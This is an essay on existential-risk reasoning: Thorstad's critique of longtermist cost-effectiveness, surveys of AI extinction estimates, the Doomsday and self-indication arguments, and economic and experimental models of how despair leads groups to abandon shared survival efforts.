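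The second mistake is to ignore background risk. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its level. They assumed humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of biological risk, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50.

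If the total risk from all causes is 20 percent a century, Thorstad finds that the cost of saving a year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers biological risk only this century, the cost rises again to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

Assuming a permanent risk of 20 percent a century makes a large difference, because it gives humanity only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. With a total risk of 1 percent a century, a programme that works only in the present century costs between $1,800 and $5,000 per year of life. That is still more than the charities' cost, but less than the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments are willing to pay.

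Thorstad's third correction is that there may be far fewer future people than some longtermists assume. They multiply the number of people the Earth could support by the time it will stay habitable, but birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around the end of this century. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. One percentage point of survival would then be worth 200 to 300 million future lives, plus 82 million of the people alive now. That supports a large effort, but not sacrificing nearly everything else.

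Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the question in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), said that low fertility is unlikely to last indefinitely, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He also noted that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad answers the fertility argument in his paper by noting that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. Neither side can be confident about birth rates thousands of years from now.

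### The replies

Thorstad's critics mainly object to the assumption that the same risk keeps returning forever. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes dangers that continue for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, much of that risk may be gone. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it never posed a danger.

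Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction also affects how likely humanity is to survive. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18 percent. Averaging the rates first would give less than 1 percent, because that method ignores how much longer humanity would probably last if the lower rate is right.

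The post gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a similar argument with larger numbers. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity could ever reduce its risk to almost nothing, and a 10 percent chance that no other danger would kill everyone first, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100. That hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people. Even if that figure has only a 0.01 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk by 1 part in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ expected lives.

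With numbers like these, almost any effect on survival outweighs all near-term good, however unlikely survival is. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that the expected value is clearly infinite. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* pointed out that if any chance of an infinite reward makes an action infinitely valuable, every action that leaves such a chance open has the same infinite value. The calculation then can't help anyone choose between them.

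Another commenter thought the reply had changed the argument for preventing extinction. Originally, people only had to believe that some technology was dangerous and that the future could be large. Now they also had to believe that the technology, if used well, could remove every other risk. People who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to believe this.

In his blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad quotes the passage about 10⁵² people and objects that critics give his opponents' claims substantial probabilities without substantial new arguments for them. The 10 percent figures are indeed invented. But to assume that risk stays at 20 percent a century forever is also to make a strong claim about the distant future, and a critic who gives lasting safety almost no chance needs an argument too.

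The dispute is partly about how likely it is that humanity is in a time of perils, after which risk will fall sharply. Suppose this period lasts two centuries, with a 20 percent risk in each, and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent per century. If this scenario is certain, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, adds 160 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the scenario has a 1 percent chance of being right, and risk otherwise stays at 20 percent per century, the same cut adds 1.7 centuries. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the cut adds hardly more than the tenth of a century given by the simplest model, in which risk is constant.

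Whether the safety would last also matters. If the later risk is usually 0.01 percent but returns to 20 percent in one century out of every hundred, the safe future is worth fewer than 500 centuries instead of nearly 10,000. A treaty that holds for a few generations and then collapses might produce this pattern.

Background risk can greatly affect the value of a specific project, such as asteroid monitoring. In the discussion that Mathers started, a participant called Trammell defended donating to asteroid monitoring. He cited an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that such donations do more than twice as much good in the long run as the best global health charity does in the short run. The effect on humanity's chance of survival is small, but astronomers can estimate it well. Another participant replied that the long-run benefit looks much smaller to someone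 who expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few decades. If AI will soon either kill everyone or watch for asteroids far better than people can, today's telescopes protect humanity for perhaps thirty years, so their value depends mostly on the impacts they would help prevent in that time.

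## How sure anyone can be that extinction is coming

Humanity has never died out, so nobody can estimate its chance of surviving a new danger by counting past cases. Estimates come instead from asking people for a number or from arguments that produce one. Nearly all the recent surveys are about AI.

### What people estimate

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The median had been 5 percent in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and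 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

A survival probability of a few percent would be an extreme answer to this question. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of the 2023 answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Only about one researcher in twenty answered above 70 percent, and at least as many answered zero or very close to it.

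Even these estimates cover both extinction and futures in which people live on without control over what happens to them. Such a future might still have some value. The question also has no time limit, and AI is the only danger it covers.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and only about 10 percent replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In a discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that if they were three times as likely to do so, the share of researchers who saw a 10 percent risk would be about 20 percent, not the 40 percent the survey suggested. The same correction would reduce the 51 percent in the later round to about 26. But *Portfolio* notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

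Asking a different group can matter far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before it started, gave a mean of 50.5 percent.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain why such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart. Answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording.

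The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, used a clearer time limit and a lower bar than extinction. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
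|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction, from any cause, at 15 percent by 2100. They must therefore think extinction from AI is no more likely than that, and they probably think it is much less likely.

Some people inside the AI companies are more worried. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though he gave no number,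 according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

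The highest figures come from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving gave no time limit in that statement, and that Williams reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nanda and Irving were speaking to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that interviewed current and former staff of the big AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that too many of them work on safety.

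None of these people puts humanity's chance of survival at only a few percent, though some of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI did. By contrast, superforecasters in the tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 percent.

Figures with different time limits and conditions are hard to compare. If Hubinger's 10 percent applied to each decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54 percent. If it covers a single transition to superintelligence, the chance might stay near 10 percent. Williams's 70 percent applies only to a world without regulation or a slowdown. If there is an even chance that governments or companies will act, and acting would cut the risk to 10 percent, the overall risk is 40 percent.

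Agreement between estimates also means little if they have a common origin. Kauk put AI Impacts' 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Researchers' answers varied much more. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have already published. Researchers who read one another's essays can have the same problem.

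### The limit set by possible error

Someone with a strong argument for doom may estimate a chance of survival far lower than any in the surveys, such as one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it is the chance of survival if the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake.

Write e for the chance that the argument is unsound, s for the chance of survival if it is sound, and t for the chance of survival if it is not. The overall chance is then

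p = (1 − e)s + et.

If s is one in a million, e is 5 percent and t is 50 percent, p is about 2.5 percent. Almost all of this comes from the product et, and p can't be lower than et however small s is. If humanity did survive, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument.

Ord and his co-authors mainly studied the opposite case, in which scientists calculate that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They point out that doubt also lowers extremely high estimates of risk.

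An argument that extinction is coming can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Suppose it has a 98 percent chance of using an adequate theory, a 97 percent chance of applying that theory with an adequate model, and a 99.9 percent chance of calculating correctly. Although each part is very likely to be right, the argument has about a 5 percent chance of failing somewhere.

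Error rates in published science suggest that a 5 percent allowance is not excessive. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though many were only slips in rounding or copying. An argument about an unprecedented event is probably less reliable, since nobody can check it against earlier cases. Forecasts of the end of the world have failed many times, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast.

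The result depends as much on t as on e. This table shows et, the lowest that the chance of survival can be:

| Chance that the argument is unsound | If survival would then be 1% likely | If 10% likely | If 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

A mistaken argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who finds a flaw in one argument for extinction but has other reasons to expect it should use a low t, and then even a 20 percent chance of error leaves little hope. Independent arguments also lower the minimum for p. If two of them each have a 5 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 0.25 percent, and if survival would then be 50 percent likely, this adds only an eighth of a percentage point to p. But arguments for the same conclusion often share a theory. If that theory has a 2 percent chance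 of being wrong, and survival would then be 50 percent likely, p can't fall below 1 percent however many arguments rely on it.

The formula mainly rules out estimates such as zero or one in a million. It doesn't mean that a person who says 2 percent should say 4, because they may already have allowed for mistakes and shouldn't do so twice.

It also doesn't show that effort would help. The extra survival probability may come from worlds where the danger was never real, and effort would save no one there. But suppose the argument is wrong in a way that makes survival difficult but possible, and a project would add one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival in that case. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong in this way, the project adds 0.05 points overall, or about 4.1 million expected lives. If the argument is sound, even doubling humanity's chance of survival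 would save only about 8,200 expected lives.

A pessimist should therefore choose projects mainly for how well they would work if the pessimism is mistaken. The pessimist still multiplies the benefit by 5 percent and subtracts any harm the project would do in the other 95 percent of cases, which distinguishes this approach from the convenient assumptions Yudkowsky warned about, though the two can look alike.

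### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed one argument for near certainty, the Doomsday argument, which doesn't depend on facts about AI, asteroids or any other particular danger. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as all the humans who will ever live.

Suppose you think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. You also know your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. Say it is 60 billion. The chance that a random human has that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, so your rank is 1,000 times as likely if the total is small. This shifts the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in favor of the small total, which leaves the large one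 with a probability of about 0.1 percent.

The long future has 1,000 times as many lives at stake, which roughly cancels out its lower probability. A 0.1 percent chance of 200 trillion lives gives an expected 200 billion lives. If the long future contained 200 quadrillion people instead, its probability would fall to about one in a million, and the expected number would still be about 200 billion. If the starting odds are even, the expected number can't exceed 200 billion, however large the long future is.

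This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies an all-in strategy by the size of the future. Suppose a project would raise the chance of the long future from 50 to 51 percent on the ordinary evidence, adding about 2 trillion expected lives. Once the Doomsday argument is applied, the chance rises only from 0.0999 to 0.1040 percent, which adds about 8 billion. The argument therefore reduces the project's value but doesn't make it worthless, since 8 billion is as many people as are alive now.

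The Doomsday argument also doesn't show that extinction is close. At about 130 million births a year, roughly today's rate, the other 140 billion people in the smaller total would take about a thousand years to be born. A third possibility is that humanity dies out in ten years, after about 61.3 billion people have lived. If this possibility starts with a probability of 1 percent and the two longer futures split the rest equally, the argument raises the chance of extinction within ten years to about 6 percent. The thousand-year future gets about 94 percent and the longest one gets 0.1 percent. So a person can accept the argument, expect humanity to die out within a few thousand years, and still think humanity will probably survive the danger it faces now.

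One objection is that the earliest humans could have reasoned the same way and been badly wrong. A supporter can reply that even a good rule will mislead some people. If everyone who ever lives assumes that they are not among the first 0.1 percent of humans, 99.9 percent of them will be right.

It is less clear who should count as "everyone". The group you compare yourself with, called the reference class, might include earlier human species or digital minds, or leave out people who never thought about the question. Bostrom argues that the conclusion depends too much on this choice to be scientifically objective. In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is less troubled, because all reasoning from frequencies involves choosing a class of similar cases.

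### The self-indication assumption

The main reply keeps the shift towards a short future but adds another in the opposite direction. According to the self-indication assumption, you should give more credence to possible worlds with more observers, roughly because you were more likely to exist in one of them. This makes the 200-trillion future 1,000 times as likely as the smaller one before you consider your birth rank. Your birth rank then cuts those odds by a factor of 1,000, which brings them back to even. The two shifts cancel whatever the reference class is, as long as you use the same one for both.

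However, the self-indication assumption has a strange consequence. Suppose two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers. Someone who accepts the assumption should be almost sure that the theory with more observers is true, without doing any experiment. Bostrom has used this example to argue against the assumption.

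Mogensen uses it to make a narrower reply. You know that you are at a particular place and time, and that one observer is there whether humanity's future is short or long. He argues that once you know this, your birth rank gives you no further evidence about how long the future will be.

Even with this dispute unsettled, the Doomsday argument can't make a short future nearly certain, because the argument may be wrong. If it has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and short and long futures are equally likely if it isn't, then the long future has a probability of about 2.6 percent and is worth roughly 5 trillion expected lives instead of 200 billion. A larger future would contain more lives, and its probability could not fall below 2.5 percent, so the lower probability would no longer cancel out the additional lives. Whether such a small chance of so many lives should guide anyone's choices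 is a separate question.

### Total or average welfare

The researcher Stuart Armstrong avoids choosing between the two assumptions by asking what people should do instead of what they should believe. He calls this approach anthropic decision theory and concludes that it produces no real Doomsday argument. People who want the highest average welfare may still act as though they had accepted the argument, but only because of what they value.

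The same two futures, at even odds, illustrate this. Suppose one benefit would go to someone alive now, and an equal benefit would go to someone who will exist only if the future is long. A person who values total welfare counts the future benefit at half the present one, because it has a 50 percent chance of reaching anyone. A person who values average welfare divides each benefit by the number of people who ever live. They divide the present benefit by 200 billion if the future is short and by 200 trillion if it is long. They always divide the future benefit by 200 trillion, because its recipient exists only in the long future.

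The future benefit is 1/1,001 of the present one, or about 0.1 percent. This is exactly the probability of the long future under the Doomsday argument. Yet the person who values average welfare still thinks the long future is 50 percent likely.

In Armstrong's own model, each generation can use a resource or leave it to grow for the next. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving to the next generation, the resource would grow by 40 percent, and the total number of people who have ever lived would grow by 20 percent. For someone who values total welfare, leaving the resource is worth 1.12 times as much as using it (0.8 × 1.4), so they leave it. Someone who values average welfare also divides by 1.2, gets 0.93, and uses the resource now. They behave like a person who values total welfare but thinks survival is only 67 percent likely. If the population grows unevenly over many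 generations, the effect can be larger or smaller.

For a person who values the average quality of life, more people are not a gain in themselves, so survival matters mainly if future lives will be better than the average life so far. If they will be worse, the person has a reason to want humanity to end, however likely it is to survive. In the break-even test, these disagreements are about V, the value of survival, and give nobody a reason to lower p.

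### Evidence from our own importance

Mogensen rejects the Doomsday argument but offers a related one that he thinks avoids its main flaw. If humanity is in a time of perils, with lasting safety to follow, people alive today have extraordinary influence over the future. He measures a person's importance by the expected difference their most consequential available action would make to the total value of history. On that measure, someone who could have reduced the risk of extinction is important even if they never tried.

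He supposes that 10 billion people live during the time of perils, and that each is more important than anyone who lives at another time. If humanity dies out after 100 billion people, these 10 billion are the most important 10 percent. If it goes on to 100 trillion, they are the most important 0.01 percent. A random human would therefore be 1,000 times as likely to belong to the group if the future were short. Someone in the group who started out thinking extinction had a 5 percent chance should raise that to 98 percent.

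The exact numbers make little difference. According to the *Summary* of the paper by Riley Harris, the chance of extinction would still rise to about 96 percent if the short future had 200 billion people in total. The number of important people hardly matters either, provided it is the same in both futures.

Someone who applies the self-indication assumption without restriction can cancel this shift too, because the assumption makes the future with 100 trillion people 1,000 times as likely to begin with. Mogensen relies on his narrower reply about place, time and birth rank, which he argues leaves the evidence from importance intact.

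But Mogensen sees another way to avoid the conclusion. The argument assumes that people today can greatly affect humanity's long-run future. If we instead become much less confident of that, we have no surprising importance to explain and no new reason to expect extinction. Mogensen thinks the evidence can support either response, but slightly prefers the view that we are not so important.

Neither response fully supports acting as if humanity is doomed. Someone who still believes they are important must expect extinction, but must also believe that people can still do something significant about it. Someone who stops believing they are important has less reason to work on humanity's long-run survival and more reason to favour doing good in the near term, even though humanity may well survive.

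## How giving up, or desperate action, can destroy the remaining chance

People who are certain of extinction can make it more likely, even if they exaggerated the danger at first. A rescue might need a rocket launch site, stored grain and a treaty with a rival, but people who expect nobody to be alive in twenty years may see little point in maintaining them. People who act as if they are doomed can therefore do more harm than if they only withheld their own effort, because they also use up things that other people's efforts rely on.

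Suppose a comet will hit Earth in ten years unless three independent things go right. Researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding a way to deflect it. The launch system has a 50 percent chance of still working when they do, and the major governments have a 40 percent chance of still cooperating. Humanity's chance of survival is then 2 percent. Now suppose the governments give up and stop maintaining the launch site. If this cuts the chance of a working launch system to 25 percent, the chance of survival falls to 1 percent. If giving up also halves the other two chances, it falls to 0.25 percent.

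The first of these losses, from 2 to 1 percent, means about 82 million fewer people survive in expectation. A person who would live another 30 years after the danger loses about 110 days of expected life. The festivals are justified only if they do each person at least as much good as those days would. Some people might accept this loss for ten years of festivals, but the loss is greater if future generations count.

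Using up or selling resources lowers the chance of survival only if those resources could have helped in a rescue. For example, selling the rocket fuel lowers it, but drinking all the wine in a cellar doesn't.

Trust can disappear even if everyone stays calm and estimates the odds correctly. Suppose a country would gain 1 unit by breaking an agreement to share data on the comet, but would lose 10 units of trade later if humanity survived. If survival were certain, the country would keep the agreement. At a 2 percent chance of survival, the expected loss of trade is only 0.2 units, so it would break it. To see a reason to keep it, the government would have to notice that the agreement itself affects survival. If breaking it would cut humanity's chance by one percentage point, and survival is worth 1,000 units to the country, the expected loss grows by 10 units, which far exceeds the 1 unit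 gained.

### The idle argument

Cicero's *de Fato* (1914 edition), a dialogue from 44 BC, discusses the argument that effort is pointless because the outcome is already settled. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't save you, so there is no point in calling one. Greek philosophers called this the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all their life. Cicero adds that the argument doesn't depend on fate, and is just as strong or weak if it has always been true that you will recover.

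The idle argument leads to fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines as the view that the future is inevitable and people are powerless to shape it. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument because some events can happen only together with others. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal". If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, calling the doctor is as much part of your fate as recovering.

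Chrysippus allowed that other outcomes are fixed whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a particular day. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* call this a poor example, because the day of Socrates' death depends on what he does.

The sceptic Carneades thought this reply too hasty. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether you call the doctor, and nothing is in your power. But some things are in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate. A later form of the idle argument, from Alexander of Aphrodisias, may be harder for the Stoics to answer. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends it as the only argument in Alexander's book on fate that works against the Stoics.

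Giving up because of a low forecast is a mistake, whether or not people have free will, because the forecast may already account for the possibility that people give up. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that governments will keep working on a danger, and that humanity has a 5 percent chance of survival if they do and none if they don't. The forecaster correctly announces a 2 percent chance of survival. A government that stops because of this forecast has misread it, since the chance is 5 percent if all governments carry on.

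Chrysippus's reply shows only that effort may matter. Calling a doctor is useless if the doctor has no remedy for the illness, and we can conclude this without any argument about fate.

### Using things up before the end

Economists have worked out how the best use of a resource depends on whether people can influence the danger. A model with two periods is enough to show the difference. A community has a stock of supplies. It consumes c before the danger and leaves s for afterwards. Write u(c) for the value of consuming c now and W(s) for the value of surviving with s left. The community maximises

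u(c) + pW(s).

If the danger is fixed, the best plan satisfies

u′(c) = pW′(s).

The community should consume its stores until the value of consuming one more unit now equals the expected value of leaving it for survivors. Suppose it has 100 units, and each doubling of consumption adds the same value whether it happens now or later. If survival is certain, the community should consume 50 units and leave 50. If the chance of survival is 2 percent, it should consume about 98 and leave about 2. Using up nearly all the stores is sensible here because leaving more would not help anyone survive.

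If the chance of survival depends on what the community leaves, the condition becomes

u′(c) = pW′(s) + p′(s)W(s).

The new term is the increase in the chance of survival from leaving one more unit of supplies, multiplied by the whole value of survival. It does not include p, the chance of survival itself. A low p means that supplies have almost no expected value as a benefit to those who survive, but it does not make them less useful for helping people survive.

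In the same example, suppose doubling consumption is worth about 0.7 on some scale of value. With 98 units consumed and 2 left, consuming one unit less loses about 0.01, and leaving that unit to survivors gains about the same. If leaving it also raises the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point, and survival is worth 200 on this scale, that adds 0.02. The total gain is then about 0.03, three times the loss.

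### The fishery that might collapse

In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (2010), Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener study the same choice over many years. A fishery owner decides how many fish to leave in the water, knowing that the stock might one day collapse for good. The hazard rate λ is how likely the collapse is per unit of time. If λ is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years. G(s) is the yearly growth of a stock of size s, and r is the discount rate.

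With no danger, the owner should keep the stock at which

G′(s) = r.

At that point one more fish left in the sea adds to the future catch at the same rate as the money from selling it would earn interest. If the owner can't influence the danger, the condition becomes

G′(s) = r + λ.

A fixed danger adds to the discount rate, as in Tsur and Zemel's work on climate change, so the owner leaves fewer fish in the water. Polasky and his co-authors cite William Reed's similar result that a forest owner who fears a fire should cut timber sooner.

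If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the condition is

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)G(s)/(r + λ(s)).

The last term is negative because λ falls as the stock grows, so it is a reason to keep more fish. It can be larger or smaller than the effect of discounting, so the danger can be a reason for the owner to be more cautious or less. The paper traces this line of research to Maureen Cropper's 1976 model, in which pollution might cross an unknown threshold and reduce utility to zero. It lists Clarke and Reed's 1994 pollution study among those that reached the same ambiguous result.

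Numbers make the ambiguity easier to see. Let s be the stock as a share of the most the sea can support, let growth be s(1 − s) and let the discount rate be 5 percent. The formulas then give these stocks:

| Hazard rate per year | Best stock to keep |
|---|---|
| Zero | 47.5% |
| 0.2, whatever the owner does | 37.5% |
| 0.95 or more, whatever the owner does | None |
| 0.4(1 − s)², so a full stock is safe | About 73% |
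| 0.5 + 0.05(1 − s)², so most of the danger is fixed | About 22% |

An owner who is almost sure to lose the fishery soon and can't prevent it should catch all the fish at once. But if restraint could remove the danger, the owner should leave far more fish uncaught than if there were no danger. In the last row, restraint reduces the danger a little, but not enough to outweigh the part it can't change.

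That owner can lose only the fish, but extinction would destroy everything else too. Suppose the collapse in the last row also destroyed other things whose yearly value is forty times that of the fishery's largest sustainable catch. The best stock would then rise from 22 to about 59 percent. If V is large, even a small influence over the danger can be a reason for restraint.

Some regime shifts leave the stock alive but make it grow more slowly. Polasky and colleagues find that a fixed danger of such a shift doesn't change the best policy beforehand, but a danger that depends on the stock always calls for more caution. Extinction is more like total collapse than slower growth, so their argument for caution doesn't automatically apply to it. Their model also leaves out learning, although a manager might discover more about the danger by watching how the stock responds.

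*Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) notes that models of such resources usually assume a depleted stock is less able to withstand a shock. The paper also examines whether catching less can restore a collapsed ecosystem. That question is useful for a fishery, but it doesn't apply to an extinct species, which can't recover.

### How despair spreads

The sole owner of a fishery decides alone, but when survival depends on many contributors, each must also guess what the others will do. Suppose six of ten countries must keep paying for a project that gives humanity a 2 percent chance of survival. Each payment costs 1 unit, and each country values survival at 250 units, so the project is worth 5 units to every country if it goes ahead.

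If exactly six countries pay, none of them has a reason to stop, because a country that withdrew would save 1 unit and lose 5. The other four have no reason to join, since the project is already going ahead. But it is also stable for no country to pay, because one country paying alone would lose 1 unit and achieve nothing. The danger, the costs and the value of survival are the same in both cases, and only the countries' expectations differ.

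Now suppose each of the six thinks that every other member is 80 percent likely to keep paying, independently. The chance that the other five all keep paying is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so paying is worth 1.6 units in expectation and costs 1. If this confidence falls to 70 percent, the chance falls to about 17 percent, paying is worth only 0.84, and all six should stop. One government publicly calling the project hopeless might be enough to lower confidence this much, even if that government keeps paying.

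A lower chance of survival also makes the group more fragile. Each member needs to be at least 72 percent confident in each of the others when the chance is 2 percent, and at least 83 percent confident when it is 1 percent.

An agreement could remove much of this problem by returning everyone's money if fewer than six countries paid. A member could then pay without fear of wasting its unit. This works for money held in a common account, but not for scientists' years of work or a factory that a government has already converted.

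### Giving up in the laboratory

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested whether groups would pay to avoid a shared loss. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, each group had six players with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, and the fund went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it didn't, everyone risked losing what they had left, with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent depending on the group.

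At a 90 percent risk, players who each give €20 and reach the target keep €20, while players who give nothing keep an average of €4. Even so, only about half of the groups reached the target. At a 50 percent risk, giving €20 and giving nothing are worth the same on average, and at 10 percent players do better by giving nothing.

Groups gave more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players would have done better to give nothing. In a group that collects €118, the players have about €20 each left, and at a 90 percent risk they can expect to keep only €2. Someone who expects others to fall short therefore has a reason to stop giving, which is partly why pessimism can be self-fulfilling.

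To look more closely at how groups fail, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of 3, 7 or 11. The groups played ten rounds of a similar game, with a 50 percent chance of loss if they missed the target. In some groups, players could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether others should do more, and see one another's answers.

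| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Among groups that couldn't communicate, those that failed usually fell slightly behind at first and then much further. If everyone had played at random, 95 percent of failed groups would have ended with smaller deficits than these groups did. Groups that communicated but still failed kept trying and typically missed narrowly. Two repetitions, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries, gave similar results.

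Each condition had only eight groups of each of the two larger sizes, so the difference between 10 and 20 percent is about one group. Giving up was also not always a mistake. A group of seven needed 140 units and could contribute at most 28 a round. If it had collected less than 84 with two rounds left, it could no longer succeed, and any further contribution was wasted. But with five or more rounds left, any group could still make up any deficit.

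People also stopped paying for reasons other than despair. Wang and colleagues sorted players into three types by how they played. One type, the free riders, gave an average of 0.77 units a round, when everyone needed to give 2. They were mostly pessimistic about reaching the target, but seemed fairly content and rarely asked others to do more. Communication had little effect on them, and helped mainly by keeping more generous players from stopping when the group fell behind.

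When players who communicated were asked whether they would lose their remaining money if the group failed, 60.6 percent said yes, although they knew the chance was 50 percent. The players still kept contributing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little unwarranted fear may encourage action, but they asked this question only in groups that could communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fear from that of communication.

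In both games, a group that paid enough was completely safe, and everyone knew how much was enough. People trying to prevent extinction have neither advantage. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which players who didn't know the exact target tended to let others pay and missed the target more often.

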